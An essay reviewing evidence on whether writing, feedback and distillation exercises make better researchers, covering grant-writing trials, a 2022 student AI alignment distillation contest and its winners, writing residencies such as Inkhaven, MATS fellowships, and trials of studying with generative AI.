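Few good studies test whether help with research writing leads to better research. *Getting the Grant* (Aleksunes, Ebanks and Chen, 2021) is more typical. It describes a monthly grant-writing group whose 17 members submitted 53 applications in a year. Of the applications reviewed, 42% won funding or came close, but there was no comparison group. *Biosciences Proposal Bootcamp* describes a programme of structured feedback from peers and faculty. Of the participants who responded, 96% said their proposals had improved at least moderately, and 76% said the same of their research project or question. The second figure is interesting because choosing a question is the skill that distillation exercises least. But people are poor judges of their own progress, and asking their supervisors may not help. *Faculty mentors', graduate students', and performance-based assessments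 of students' research skill development* (Feldon, Maher and colleagues, 2014) found that students and their mentors mostly named different strengths and weaknesses.

The best recent evidence is a randomised trial, *Grant writing coaching groups* (Okuyemi, Weber-Main and colleagues, 2026). It put 367 early-career biomedical researchers into small groups that met every two weeks for five months, where a coach and the other members commented on drafts. Each participant also had a mentor who knew their subject. In a randomly chosen half of the groups, the mentor had to review an early draft for the coach, attend at least one session, and meet with the coach and the participant to compare feedback. In the other half, the mentor and the coach had no contact.

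Among faculty members, 58 of 137 (42%) won a national grant when their mentors were involved in this way, compared with 37 of 134 (28%) when they weren't. The two groups were about equally likely to apply, so the difference came mostly from how often their applications succeeded. Access to 18 more months of individual coaching had no statistically significant effect. Among the 96 postdoctoral researchers, involving the mentor made almost no difference.

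The result suggests that it matters who gives the feedback, so a distiller might benefit from comments by someone who knows the original research. But a grant rewards one proposal, and the mentors may have fixed the proposals without making the participants better at research. Scoring the next proposal each participant wrote alone would test this.

The trial can't show how much coaching helped compared with no coaching, because every group had it. Participants won grants more often than applicants nationally (43% against 17.6% for one major type of grant), but the organisers had admitted only people with the background, preliminary data and time to compete. They also turned away 158 eligible applicants because the groups were full. Tracking how those people did would have given a fairer comparison.

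Writing a paper with a supervisor is a more intensive form of feedback. Feldon, Shukla and Maher (2016), in *Faculty–student coauthorship as a means to enhance STEM graduate students' research skills*, found that students who had done this developed better research skills over a year than students who hadn't. This is only weak support for the training claim, because supervisors may have chosen to write with their most promising students, and co-authors share the research as well as the writing.

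Practice without much feedback may do little. In *Postdocs' Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students' Skill Development*, Feldon, Litson and colleagues followed the students from the boot-camp study for four years and collected a piece of research writing from each student every year. About half the students' skills stayed flat or declined slightly, even though they were doing research as well as writing about it.

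Students were more likely to improve steadily if postdoctoral researchers took an active part in their laboratory's discussions. The odds ratio was 4.2, though the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 11. Feldon and colleagues describe this as over four times as likely, which overstates the difference. If 20% of students improved steadily in laboratories without active postdocs, an odds ratio of 4.2 would mean that 51% did so in laboratories with them, about two and a half times the share. Laboratories with active postdocs may also differ in other ways, such as having more money. Supervisors' mentoring did not predict improvement.

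## The 2022 student distillation contest and what its winners did next

EA UC Berkeley, a student group in the effective altruism movement, ran a contest for student distillers in spring 2022, after Wentworth's call for distillers. Unlike the studies of doctoral students, which graded each person's writing more than once, the contest graded each student only once, so it could not measure change.

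The organiser's main aims in *Calling for Student Submissions*, the call for entries, were to let students test their fit for alignment work, to help those who might be good at it build social capital, and to reach computer science students who had never heard of the field. Useful distillations were a possible extra benefit. The call doesn't promise to make anyone better at research, so the contest would have succeeded by its own standards even if it only found people who were already able.

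Entrants chose a paper or post, identified the ideas that needed explaining, and explained them more clearly with a new example or application. They could also propose their own solution to the problem the research addressed. Asking for something new was sensible because it made it harder for entrants to just write down what they already knew without reworking it.

Students had five or six weeks to enter, as the call lists a deadline of 20 May and the *AIMS Distillation Contest Submission Form* lists 27 May. In all, 165 people registered interest, and the organiser counted 48 entries from 26 universities after removing duplicates and superseded versions. At Berkeley itself, 30 people registered and 5 entered.

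The prizes came to $9,000. The organiser spent 60 to 80 hours on the contest and other people spent about 70, for a total of 130 to 150. The entrants probably spent more time than that. If each of the 48 entries took three days, as the distillation of Wentworth's conditional-probability post did, they took over 1,100 hours in total. Whether the contest was a good use of time depends a lot on what the students got out of those hours, which the organiser did not measure.

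### How the judges scored the entries

Two of the five judges, all of whom worked in alignment, read each entry. They gave marks for depth of understanding, clarity, concision, originality of insight and accessibility. They could add as many points as they liked for an "X-factor", an exceptional quality that the other criteria missed, and they also gave a separate rating out of ten that ignored the rubric. The call for entries had listed rigour as a criterion too, but the organiser's account of the final rubric doesn't include it.

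Some judges mark harshly, so the organiser divided each score by the average of all the scores that judge had given:

adjusted score = score ÷ judge's average score

A 50 from a judge whose average was 40 became 50 ÷ 40 = 1.25, while a 50 from a judge who averaged 60 would have become 0.83. Dividing by the judge's average corrects for harsh or generous judges, but not for one who spreads marks more widely than the others. It is also fair only if every judge received an equally good batch. The five judges shared 96 readings, or about 19 entries each, and if several of the best entries happened to go to the same judge, they would have scored lower because they were compared with one another.

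Nineteen entries scored above average with both judges. The organiser ranked these entries by each judge's adjusted scores and added the two ranks together. An entry ranked 2nd and 9th would total 11 and lose to one ranked 4th and 5th, which would total 9. The organiser also looked at entries on which the judges disagreed. One of them turned out to have an error in its recorded scores and received $500.

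If half of all scores were above average and the judges had scored at random, about 12 of the 48 entries would have scored above average with both judges. In fact, 19 did, which suggests that the judges agreed to some extent. But if a few very poor entries had pulled the averages down, so that 60% of scores were above average, chance alone would have produced about 17.

There were 17 prizes: one of $2,500, one of $1,250, six of $500 and nine of $250. Three more entries received honourable mentions. More than a third of the entries won money, so the prizewinners are a fairly broad group, and most of what can be said about quality concerns the top two.

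### First prize: selection theorems

Adam Khoja, a Berkeley undergraduate, won with *Understanding Selection Theorems*, a distillation of a research proposal by Wentworth. A selection theorem is a result about what kinds of agent do well in an environment that keeps successful agents and discards the rest. The selection might come from evolution, a market that bankrupts bad traders, or a researcher who keeps some designs and scraps others. Wentworth wants such theorems to describe an agent's "type signature", which covers its parts, what kind of mathematical object each one is, and how they connect to each other and the world.

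Khoja's main contribution is to make this easy to picture, using floor-cleaning robots as examples. Robot A rates a mopped floor as cleaner with polish on it, but rates a polished floor as cleaner without it, so it applies and removes polish forever. If it is shown a photograph of another room, it behaves as though it has moved there. Robot B polishes the floor once and goes on to the next room, and it tries to look past any photograph it is shown. An owner who keeps whichever robots work best will end up with robots built more like B. A third robot stands still next to the mop repeating "pick up mop", because it produces instructions in English instead of signals to its motors.

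Khoja then restates a known coherence theorem as a selection theorem. It assumes that an environment selects agents by how much of some resource they gather. It also assumes that the agents represent possible states of the world and have some way of choosing between actions, which are bets that use up some of the resource and may return some. The best way of choosing is then equivalent to maximising expected utility, which means scoring each outcome, weighting the scores by probability and picking the bet with the highest total. Khoja warns that people often apply the theorem to real agents without checking the assumptions. The assumption about the resource is awkward because money and reproductive success, though useful labels, aren't basic features of the physical world. A better theorem would derive the resource instead of assuming it.

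The post credits many of these criticisms to Wentworth and doesn't prove anything new. It adds the robots and a clearer account of what the theorem assumes and what it derives.

It also has a flaw. Khoja traces robot A's endless polishing to a goal that takes the current state of the room as an input. One commenter, who thought this was probably the best-written entry they had seen so far, pointed out that robot B's goal probably takes the state of the room as an input too. A utility function *u* does exactly that, since it gives each state a number for the robot to increase. For B the numbers might be

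*u*(dirty) = 0, *u*(mopped) = 1, *u*(polished) = 2

The values are illustrative. Robot A has no such function, because *u*(polished) would have to be both greater and less than *u*(mopped). A's problem is that no consistent ranking fits what it does. A second commenter defended the original wording, taking it to mean that A's target changes with the room while B's stays fixed. On that reading, Khoja's wording was more imprecise than wrong. Khoja thanked the first commenter and offered to correct the post once the results were out, but the sentence was unchanged a year later.

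A commenter on the call for entries had worried that students might write distillations that seemed good but contained subtle misunderstandings only people in the field would catch. A reader of Khoja's entry pointed out one, or at least an ambiguity, in a comment of a few lines. Khoja hadn't noticed it while writing the post, and the entry still won first prize.

### Second prize: adversarial perturbations

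Gabriel Wu of Harvard came second with *The Geometry of Adversarial Perturbations*, which explains an experimental paper about networks that recognise images. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, often too faint for people to notice, that makes a network mislabel it, for example by labelling a coffeepot as a macaw. Researchers already knew how to compute such a change for one image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found single changes that each work on most images. They altered each colour value by at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255, which changed the network's label for 78% to 94% of new images, depending on which of six networks they attacked.

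Wu sorts networks into four categories, from most to least robust. In the table, *f* is the label the network gives, *I* is a real-world image, Δ is a small change, ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is some".

| Category | In words | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No small change fools the network | ∀*I* ∀Δ: *f*(*I* + Δ) = *f*(*I*) |
| 2 | Each image has a small change that fools the network | ∀*I* ∃Δ: *f*(*I* + Δ) ≠ *f*(*I*) |
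| 3 | One small change fools the network on every image | ∃Δ ∀*I*: *f*(*I* + Δ) ≠ *f*(*I*) |
| 4 | Every small change fools the network on every image | ∀*I* ∀Δ: *f*(*I* + Δ) ≠ *f*(*I*) |

Categories 2 and 3 differ only in the order of the first two symbols. The difference is like that between a burglar who needs a separate key for each house and one with a master key. The formulas are rough, as Wu says, because the real perturbations fooled the networks on most images, not all.

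The original paper contains the geometrical explanation but not this scheme, although it does contrast changes made for one image with universal ones. A network divides the space of possible images into regions, one or more for each label, and an image changes label when it crosses a boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues reasoned that if the boundaries near different images faced in unrelated directions, a universal perturbation would have to be about as large as a random one that changed the labels of as many images. The universal perturbation was at least ten times smaller. On one network, it changed the labels of 85% of images, while random changes of the same size did so for 10%.

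To check the explanation, they computed the shortest route across a boundary for many images and found that most of these routes lay close to a small set of shared directions. A change picked at random from 100 such directions fooled the network on nearly 38% of images not used to find the directions. Wu draws the images along the same side of parallel boundaries. He was tempted to draw the regions as a stack of thin pancakes but decided against it, because readers might conclude that the regions all have the same shape. Choosing a drawing made him think about what the result does and doesn't imply, which is roughly what advocates of distillation say should happen.

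Wu also states that coming up with the four categories helped him understand how adversarial perturbations relate to the geometry. This is direct testimony for the learning claim, but he thanks a friend for the discussion that inspired these ideas, so some of the credit may belong to the conversation. He also writes that the four formulas differ only in the type and order of their quantifiers (the symbols ∀ and ∃), but formulas 1 and 4 have identical quantifiers and differ in the equals sign. The slip is harmless, but it remained after careful drafting and another reader's feedback.

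### Where the winners went

Both went on to work in AI safety. Khoja's forum profile, under the name adamk, shows that he next posted a survey of inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring what somebody wants from how they behave. He also posted a summary of the spring 2023 round of SPAR, a supervised research programme at Berkeley. In 2024 he was third of twelve authors on *Safetywashing*, according to the computer science bibliography dblp. The paper is about whether tests of AI safety mostly measure a model's general capability. In 2025 he co-authored a paper on how much remote work AI can automate.

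Adam Khoja does technical and policy research at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), according to his contributor page at AI Frontiers. CAIS's research list, *AI Safety Research*, lists him as first author of *AI Deterrence by Betrayal*, from May 2026. None of this later work is about selection theorems.

Wu directed Harvard's AI safety student group and is now an alignment researcher at OpenAI, according to MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors and lists him as a mentor. In 2024 he and Jacob Hilton wrote a paper on estimating the probability of a language model's rarest outputs, based on work at the Alignment Research Center, and his 2025 undergraduate thesis was also on understanding neural networks. But a year after the contest, he had already co-written a theoretical paper on algebraic codes with two other computer scientists. A few weeks of explaining adversarial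 perturbations can't have taught him much about algebraic codes, so he seems to have been a strong mathematician before he entered.

The organiser's announcement named only these two and the six people who won $500. Callum McDougall, one of the six, soon co-led a distillation course. The later careers of the other five, and of the nine who won $250, have not been traced. So at least 3 of the 17 prizewinners (18%) went on to do something in the field. These three are probably not typical, because people who publish alignment papers are much easier to find than people who left the field.

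### Can the contest identify talent?

The organiser later asked Wentworth for feedback and reported that Wentworth thought the first-prize winner was at about the right level for SERI MATS (now MATS). The organiser took this as a sign that the contest can pick out people who could be talented at alignment research "to at least some degree".

The evidence slightly favours this modest conclusion. Suppose 16 of the 48 entrants had been at MATS level (an invented figure). Judges choosing at random would have picked one of them a third of the time, and good judges perhaps 80% of the time. One success would then be 2.4 times as likely with good judges, which would raise someone's confidence that the judges were good from 50% to about 71%. But the organiser doesn't mention a verdict on anyone who lost. If Wentworth had read five losing entries and thought three of their writers were also ready for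 MATS, his verdict on the winner would be very weak evidence of good judging.

The winners' careers since then fit the organiser's view, but a selection effect alone could explain them. In the invented example below, the contest teaches nothing and changes nobody's plans. Twelve entrants are already capable, and three quarters of them will become researchers, compared with one in nine of the others. The judges can partly tell the two groups apart.

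| Entrants | Won a prize | Winners who become researchers | Won nothing | Losers who become researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 already able | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| 36 others | 9 | 1 | 27 | 3 |
| All 48 | 17 | 7 (41%) | 31 | 6 (19%) |

Winners are twice as likely as losers to become researchers here. The entrants had also selected themselves before any judge saw their work. The number of entrants was only 29% of the number of people who had registered an interest, and students who finish an optional essay around exam time are presumably keener or better organised than those who don't.

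A prize could also change somebody's career without changing their ability. People asked the organiser for the winners' details to invite them to events, and the organiser could point to the results when someone wanted to recommend a promising student. If an invitation led one more winner in the example to become a researcher, the winners' rate would rise to 47%.

To find out whether the judges can spot talent, somebody could look up all 48 entrants, not just the winners, and see whether those with higher scores did better research later. This would take fairly little work, since the organiser had their names and scores. To learn whether the prize itself helps, one could compare people who narrowly won with people who narrowly lost, since the two groups should have been about equally good. The three honourable mentions would be a start. But one contest is too small for this. Even if four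 of the five lowest prizewinners became researchers and only one of the five best losers did, that could easily be luck, so somebody would have to combine the results of many contests.

Comparing winners with narrow losers can't show whether writing a distillation helps, because both groups wrote one. To test that, an organiser could invite a random half of the people who register an interest to enter now and ask the rest to wait a year. Everyone would then attempt the same small research task before the second half began. With 165 people and the same rate of entry, only about 24 of the 82 invited would finish a distillation. The comparison would have to include everyone invited, because comparing only the finishers with the people who waited would reintroduce self-selection. If writing raised the finishers' chance of solving the task by 20 percentage points, the two halves would differ by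 only about 6 points, too little to detect with so few people. The organiser would need a far bigger contest, or would have to pay people enough that most of them finished.

The contest did reach some newcomers. Most of the five Berkeley entrants had no previous contact with the student group, and one of these won $500. A couple later joined its reading groups or came to its social events. An earlier, smaller contest on AI safety drew only seven entries but found two talented computer science students who were new to the subject. The organiser hoped the contest would bring in a few people who would not otherwise have gone into AI safety. Even two or three would be well worth 150 hours of work, but some of these students might have found the field a year later anyway.

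### A contest for original arguments

Open Philanthropy ran a very different contest the following year, seeking new considerations that could change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. According to the *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* page on the Effective Altruism Forum, entries had to be original, and six winners shared $225,000. Schukraft reported 135 submissions in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, so about 4% won, compared with 35% in the student contest. The average prize was $37,500, compared with about $530 for the students.

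Entrants, unlike distillers, had to choose their own question and defend an answer to it. The winning entries argued, for example, that financial markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years and that evolution gives no evidence for a sudden jump in AI capabilities. The judges valued clear writing here too, and liked some entries for arguing crisply for conclusions they rejected, because that made the arguments easier to engage with.

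But such arguments are harder to judge than distillations, because there is no original text to check them against. Schukraft could easily imagine another panel reasonably choosing different winners. An employee of the funder also said that the winning entries hadn't changed its views much. Open Philanthropy thought the best recent challenge to its views was a forecasting tournament that had finished before the contest opened, and it gave the tournament's organisers a separate $75,000.

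Contests for original work may mostly reward people who already have time to do it. Someone who looked through the 16 awards of an earlier prize for alignment research couldn't find a winner with a full-time commitment to anything else, because they all either worked on alignment already or had enough financial support to concentrate on it. A student with exams in May can't compete with people who have that much time, but can explain someone else's paper in a few days.

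## Courses, fellowships and residencies built around writing

The student contest set a deadline and offered prizes but no instruction. In September 2022, Jonas Hallgren and Callum McDougall, one of the contest's prizewinners, tried to fill that gap with a six-week program on distilling. They called it a practicum because they wanted something more open-ended than a course and closer to a study circle. *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* (2022) describes the plan.

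| Week | Main work |
|---|---|
| 1 | Discuss why distillations are valuable and how to judge their impact |
| 2 | Read about how successful researchers work and write, and study what makes some foundational papers compelling |
| 3 | Practise understanding a source, by searching the literature and breaking down difficult concepts |
| 4 | Write a minimal version of a distillation |
| 5 | Expand it into a full post |
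| 6 | Review how it went, and discuss how to distil for a living |

Participants had to have finished a standard introductory course on alignment or already know the material. Hallgren and McDougall wanted three to five groups of three or four people, each with a facilitator, so the trial had room for 9 to 20 participants.

They modelled the six weeks on the scientific method. Participants would form a hypothesis about what makes a distillation helpful, test it by writing one, and revise the hypothesis in the last week. This is a weak test, because each person wrote only one piece. If readers liked it, that could be because the method worked, the writer picked a good topic, or the writer was already good at writing.

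An applicant objected that the plan began with too much theory, and suggested that everyone write a short distillation in week one, get comments, and then refine it. The biology pupils' large gains from explaining their topic a second time give this suggestion some support. It would also have given the organisers an early piece of writing to compare with the final one, which they would need at a minimum to tell whether anyone had improved.

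Another reader complained that the curriculum used the word "distillation" too broadly. Its suggested tasks included explaining how two separate areas of alignment research connect, and mapping out the arguments for different routes to advanced AI. The reader couldn't see how this differed from doing conceptual research and presenting it clearly. Hallgren replied that a distillation takes existing research and "reinterprets it in a new light", but admitted having little confidence in the categories. The definition matters for the training claim because, if participants had become better researchers by working on the broader tasks, the improvement might have come from doing research rather than from distilling it.

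Hallgren and McDougall said they might expand the practicum depending on how the trial went. There seems to be no published account of its results, and no sign that it ran again.

### Projects that grew too large

BlueDot Impact works on a much larger scale, and had trained about 3,000 people in AI safety and biosecurity when it announced a separate course called the Writing Intensive. Its ordinary courses end with a four-week project in which participants learn about a new topic and write about it. A staff member interviewed more than 30 recent participants to find out why some projects went badly. The interviews included some people who had dropped out, so they are more informative than most testimony about writing, which comes from people who kept going.

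Almost everyone said their project had been far too big. Some reached the deadline with a lot of research but no idea what they were trying to write about. They had put off choosing a narrow question because it meant giving up the others, and had told themselves they would be ready to start after reading one more thing. Others never started, or had never learned to write well.

Participants in the Writing Intensive choose a topic early. They list at least 20 ideas, cut them to a shortlist and pick one. They write the title first and revise it until it is specific. Next they outline their current hypotheses and write their conclusion in one sentence, and only then start the research. Somebody who began with "goal misgeneralization" might arrive at the title "Why a model that collects every coin may not want coins". With that title and a matching conclusion, they would know to look for experiments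 in which somebody moved the coin, and could skip most of the reinforcement learning literature.

This is close to Karnofsky's method of writing first and reading afterwards, but with a fixed end date. Participants may learn less this way, because the writers in Baaijen's thesis reported less growth in understanding when they had made an outline. Participants who treat the one-sentence conclusion as a promise rather than a guess may spend the rest of the course defending it.

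BlueDot was trying three formats: one full day, a few hours a day for a week, and a few hours a week for a month. Participants met in groups of five or six to comment on each other's drafts. The null result for boot camps and the general advantage of spreading lessons out favour the month-long format. BlueDot could have checked this by randomly assigning applicants to formats and testing them on their topics some weeks later, but the announcement doesn't mention a plan to do so. BlueDot invited readers to register their interest in a future round.

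The interviews are good evidence about why people fail to finish, but they can't show whether the people who finished learned more than they would have by reading for the same four weeks. BlueDot's argument that they do rests on the generation effect, the tendency to remember information better after producing it oneself. BlueDot asks readers to imagine one person who reads about a political phenomenon for four hours, and another who reads for two and spends two inventing examples. The second person probably would remember more, but they could invent the examples in conversation with a friend, without writing anything.

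### What became of the wave of distillations

Programmes for new researchers also used distillation as an exercise. MATS did so early on, when it was called SERI MATS. A July 2022 post with "for SERI MATS" in its title explains Evan Hubinger's "training stories", which describe how a training process should produce a safe model. AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about AI risk, had a distillation fellowship. Writers for such a site have to cover the topics its readers need, so they can't always choose what confuses them most, and they may learn little from writing an article that helps many readers.

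In a review posted under Wentworth's *Call For Distillers*, one reader explained why they found some of the distillations great and many mediocre. The reviewer was unsure how much the post had caused the wave of distillations, since the field seemed ready for one anyway. They thought that good distillation takes a lot of skill and that most of the people doing it were beginners trying to understand something. That was reasonable for each of them, but together they made the good distillations harder to find.

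Both can be true, as an invented example shows. Suppose skilled distillers publish 20 pieces a year, of which 12 are good, and then beginners add 80 more, of which 8 are good. Readers now have 20 good pieces instead of 12, but the share that is good has fallen from 60% to 20%. Keeping most beginners' pieces private, or marking them as study notes, would solve this, and the beginners would keep whatever they learned.

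The reviewer also pointed out that Wentworth had asked for distillers rather than distillations. Contests and exercises inside SERI MATS produce texts, but they don't automatically produce people who intend to keep distilling and get good at it. The contest's top two prizewinners, for example, both went on to do research.

*How to get people to produce more great exposition* (2022), the criticism that Wentworth came to agree with, had predicted early on that encouragement and money alone would mostly yield mediocre explanations. The post compares explaining to writing mathematical proofs. Bright school pupils write terrible proofs until a university course reliably fixes that, but no such course exists for explanations. The critic wanted people to study what makes an explanation work and turn the answers into techniques that others could learn. Mentors could help in the meantime, though there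 are too few of them, and they can't put much of what they know into words.

One person replied in agreement that most of the distillations they had seen in the field, including many of their own, had been "useful as a learning exercise but completely useless for most other people". This is a general impression, but the admission about their own work gives it some credibility. If it is right, judging a distillation course by the quality of its posts could badly underestimate what participants learned. It is just as easy to overestimate their learning, because an organiser can always claim that participants who wrote poor posts must have learned something.

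In a comment on the same post, Wentworth wrote that he thought the main trap in judging an explanation was that people feel they have understood it when they haven't, and that they could largely avoid this by using their new understanding for something. The same check would work for the writer, since a participant who has distilled a theorem could then try a problem that requires it. Neither the practicum's published plan nor BlueDot's includes a step like this.

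### Thirty posts in thirty days

The Inkhaven residency had less of a syllabus and required far more writing. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, hosted bloggers at its conference venue in Berkeley for all of November 2025. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who was one of the coaches, writes in *2025 Inkhaven Writing Interview* that residents had to publish at least 500 words every day or be expelled. Gwern held sessions of an hour or two roughly every other day for anyone who turned up.

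*The Inkhaven Residency* (2025) explains why the organiser, Ben Pace, chose a daily deadline. He had seen fellowships last months or even years and produce very little public writing. He also thought publishing regularly stops people from deceiving themselves about how good their work would be if they released it.

Inkhaven residents could write about anything, so it is not a distillation programme. But it is probably the most intensive writing practice offered to people around alignment, so if practice alone improves thinking, some improvement should be visible among its residents. According to henryaj's *Opinionated advice on doing Inkhaven*, the first group was heavily interested in AI, while the second also had poets, novelists and playwrights.

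All 41 residents in the first round finished, and *Looking back on Inkhaven* (2025) puts their output at a million words. At 30 posts each, that is about 800 words a post. *Metric Haven* (2025) reports that the number of posts on LessWrong rose by 57%, from 477 to 749, and the number of words by 45%, so the average post got slightly shorter. The increase came from 21 people involved in the residency and three others who copied the idea. These figures don't measure the quality of the posts.

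Pace surveyed 36 of the 41 residents at the end. In *A Statistical Analysis of Inkhaven* (2025), he reports that they rated the format of 30 posts in 30 days 6.4 out of 10 on average, with a median of 7. Including the other five residents would have put the average between 5.7, if they had all given it 1, and 6.8, if they had all given it 10. About as many residents lowered their opinion of the format during the month as raised it.

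Their comments explain the lukewarm score. One had confronted a habit of procrastinating but published "a lot of garbage filler" in the process. Several wanted to write something longer or more careful but never had time before the next deadline. One got stuck writing a single post of 600 to 1,200 words each day.

Residents also reported fairly strong growth in every area they rated except generating ideas and articulation. When Pace asked one resident about ideas, the resident said they had arrived with plenty and had come to write them up. The articulation result is more surprising, if residents took the word to mean putting thoughts into words, since daily writing seems most likely to improve that. Perhaps they were already good at it. These self-ratings come from the last days of an exhausting month, and nobody compared residents' writing before and after.

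#### Finishing things

The clearest benefit residents got from the month was finished work. In *Inkhaven Retrospective* (2025), a contributing writer who also mentored residents says that posting once a week, which had been a struggle, should now be easy. In *30 Days of Writing*, a resident recalls editing a piece until half past midnight on day 21 and understanding for the first time that a finished piece has parts that fit together and help the reader.

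Gwern has a model of why finishing matters so much. A scientific paper needs an idea, an experiment, an analysis, a write-up, a submission and a passage through review, and somebody who fails at any stage has nothing to show. If a researcher completes each of *n* stages with probability *p*, the chance of a finished paper is

*p*ⁿ

Gwern compares a researcher who completes each stage 50% of the time with one who manages 60%, and suggests that the second might publish ten papers for every one by the first. A ratio of ten would take about 13 stages. With the six stages above, the ratio is (0.6 ÷ 0.5)⁶, or about three, which is still a large difference for a small advantage at each stage.

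If a month of forced publishing raises a researcher's chance of completing each write-up from 50% to 60% and does nothing else, the researcher will publish 20% more papers. A funder counting papers would conclude that the residency had improved the researcher's work, though the quality of the ideas and experiments would not have changed. The month would still be well worth it for someone with many unpublished results.

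### Writing up old ideas and having new ones

Before the first Inkhaven, a commenter predicted that it would mainly help people who already had a backlog of ideas and needed a push to share them. In the commenter's experience, publishing a lot doesn't help form completely new ideas, because it rewards whatever is easiest to make clear. Pace expected otherwise, because when he tries to write, he often finds ideas he had built up without realising they were worth writing down.

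*Ruby's Inkhaven Retrospective* (2025) gives the fullest account of trying to do new thinking at that pace. Ruby, who worked for Lightcone, took part for a bit over a week and wrote a series on how differences in the way people's minds work might explain why they reason badly. Those posts got little attention, while the ones written as filler, on subjects like the skills of motor racing, did much better.

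Readers' votes are a poor measure of what a writer learned, and another commenter noted that quickly written posts tend to be on subjects everybody can follow. Ruby more usefully attributes the series' problems to the plan of working out new, half-thought-through ideas in public, one day at a time. That left no time to cut or reorder anything, and each post had to repeat material from earlier ones. Ruby suspects that a single long post would have been better because it would have required the whole chain of argument.

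This suggests that a daily deadline could make writing less useful for finding gaps. In the coin example, the faulty step was from "the reward strengthens whatever the model was doing" to "the model comes to want the goal". A writer who published the first claim on Monday and planned to write about the second on Tuesday might never put the two next to each other. But this is based only on Ruby's experience, and the third Inkhaven's organiser answers such criticism by listing posts from earlier rounds that he considers great, including some by Wentworth.

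Daily deadlines also leave little time for other people's criticism. The contributing writer who can now post weekly had mostly not read the comments on those 30 posts, because answering them would have taken time from the next post. If a reader had pointed out a mistake in the first week, it could have gone uncorrected all month. Several residents told Pace that they wished they had got more feedback, or that the programme had pushed them to get it, and one admitted avoiding it because it was scary. Those who did seek it out found it helpful. *I Went To A Writing Retreat And All I Got Are These 30 Blogposts* says that advisers often saw drafts before publication and that this definitely improved them. Even so, when Pace asked for the best thing about the month, 19 answers were about writing, 16 about the people, and only four about feedback or advice.

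### Who gets in

Nobody dropped out of the first Inkhaven, whereas far fewer people entered the student distillation contest than had registered interest. Much of the difference comes from admissions. Pace asked applicants for one to five pieces of their best writing, and says this decided 80% of the outcome. Residents also gave up a month and paid to attend, although scholarships were available. People who do all that are likely to finish whatever the programme is like.

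Inkhaven's second round began around 1 April 2026, according to *Inkhaven the 548th metapost*, and the third was due to run from 10 November to 11 December. Vishal Prasad, who is organising the third round and was a resident in the first two, writes in *Inkhaven 3* (2026) that he wants better and more ambitious writing this time. He says that choosing the right people is "almost certainly the dominant factor". He can be more selective because there are more applications and about 40 places, ten fewer than in the second round.

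Prasad is also adding workshops, talks, close readings, and new advisers who care more about style, which makes the results harder to interpret. If the third group writes better than the second, the workshops will seem to have worked, even if the whole improvement comes from admitting better writers. Prasad could separate the two effects by asking everyone, including applicants who narrowly missed a place, for a new piece a few months later. Judges could then compare the new pieces with the samples in the original applications without knowing who wrote what.

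MATS, which moved to three fellowships a year in 2026, has the same problem with much more money involved. Its autumn fellowship ran from 28 September to 4 December in Berkeley and London. Each fellow received research mentorship, housing, meals, $5,000 a month for living expenses and $8,000 a month for computing. If MATS prorated the monthly amounts, they came to about $29,000 per fellow.

Fellows do research with a mentor and write to report it, which is a different use of writing from the practicum's. A MATS fellow who finds a hole in the argument while drafting has the time and money to run another experiment or ask the mentor, while a distiller working alone has to rely on the paper for an answer. A supervised project also gives direct practice at choosing a question and finding out whether it was a good one.

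MATS chose its alumni from a larger pool, paid them to start and introduced them to people who hire, so the number who go on to work in alignment doesn't show that MATS makes better researchers, per dollar or at all. A beginner who can't get into MATS can still spend a few weeks writing a distillation of somebody's paper. This costs almost nothing and may produce the writing sample that gets them in.

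### A residency for new questions

*Thinkhaven*, a proposal from April 2026, would combine Inkhaven's daily deadline with mentors and coaches like those at MATS. Participants would publish 500 words of a research journal every day. Each entry would have to be clear enough for a stranger to follow and contain at least one new question, but it would not need a conclusion. Every two weeks, participants would also publish a finished 2,500-word piece so that others could criticise it.

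The proposal excludes explanations of ideas that the writer has already thought through and only wants others to understand, but it allows someone to study an unfamiliar subject and write a good explanation of it. So whether a distillation would count depends on what the writer knew at the start. This fits the difference between Byrnes's experience and that of the volunteer who distilled Wentworth's post.

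The proposer tried the format for a week, asking whether artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) needs at least one major conceptual breakthrough and how earlier breakthroughs in the field came about. One conclusion was that many innovations combine known ingredients in a fairly obvious way, but need one person who understands all the ingredients deeply. The write-up never seemed ready to publish. At Inkhaven, the proposer had written 2,000 words or more a day, working mostly from existing ideas.

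A commenter asked why the gains should last, since someone who spends a month blogging about interesting questions will have more interesting thoughts that month but may go back to normal afterwards. The proposer was quite confident that people can learn the skill, having improved at it over 14 years, but didn't know how much of a 30-day gain would be permanent. The proposer expected that to depend mostly on whether people had a reason to keep thinking new thoughts once they got home. Without one, they would probably lose the gain, just as people lose muscle when they return to a desk job after a month of physical training.

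## Writing with AI help: trials and forum rules

The advice to write distillations assumes that whoever signs the text did the explaining. That was a safe assumption when the student contest ran in spring 2022. ChatGPT came out that November, and anyone can now have an LLM turn a dense paper into a readable explanation without understanding either. People can also do most of the thinking themselves and use an LLM, for example, to explain a term or criticise a draft. Several trials have measured how much students learn when they study and write with this kind of help, with mixed results.

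### Learning a topic in 35 minutes

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) reports the strongest of these trials, with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Some students, chosen at random, could use any AI tool and had ChatGPT open in a browser tab. The others could use only ordinary websites and the library. Everyone then took a short test without help. About a week later, 204 of them came back for a longer test and a second essay, again without help.

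| Measure | Average without AI | Effect of being allowed to use AI |
|---|---|---|
| Test straight afterwards | 56.3% correct | +6.7 percentage points (effect size 0.27) |
| Test a week later | 49.5% correct | +5.1 percentage points (effect size 0.27) |

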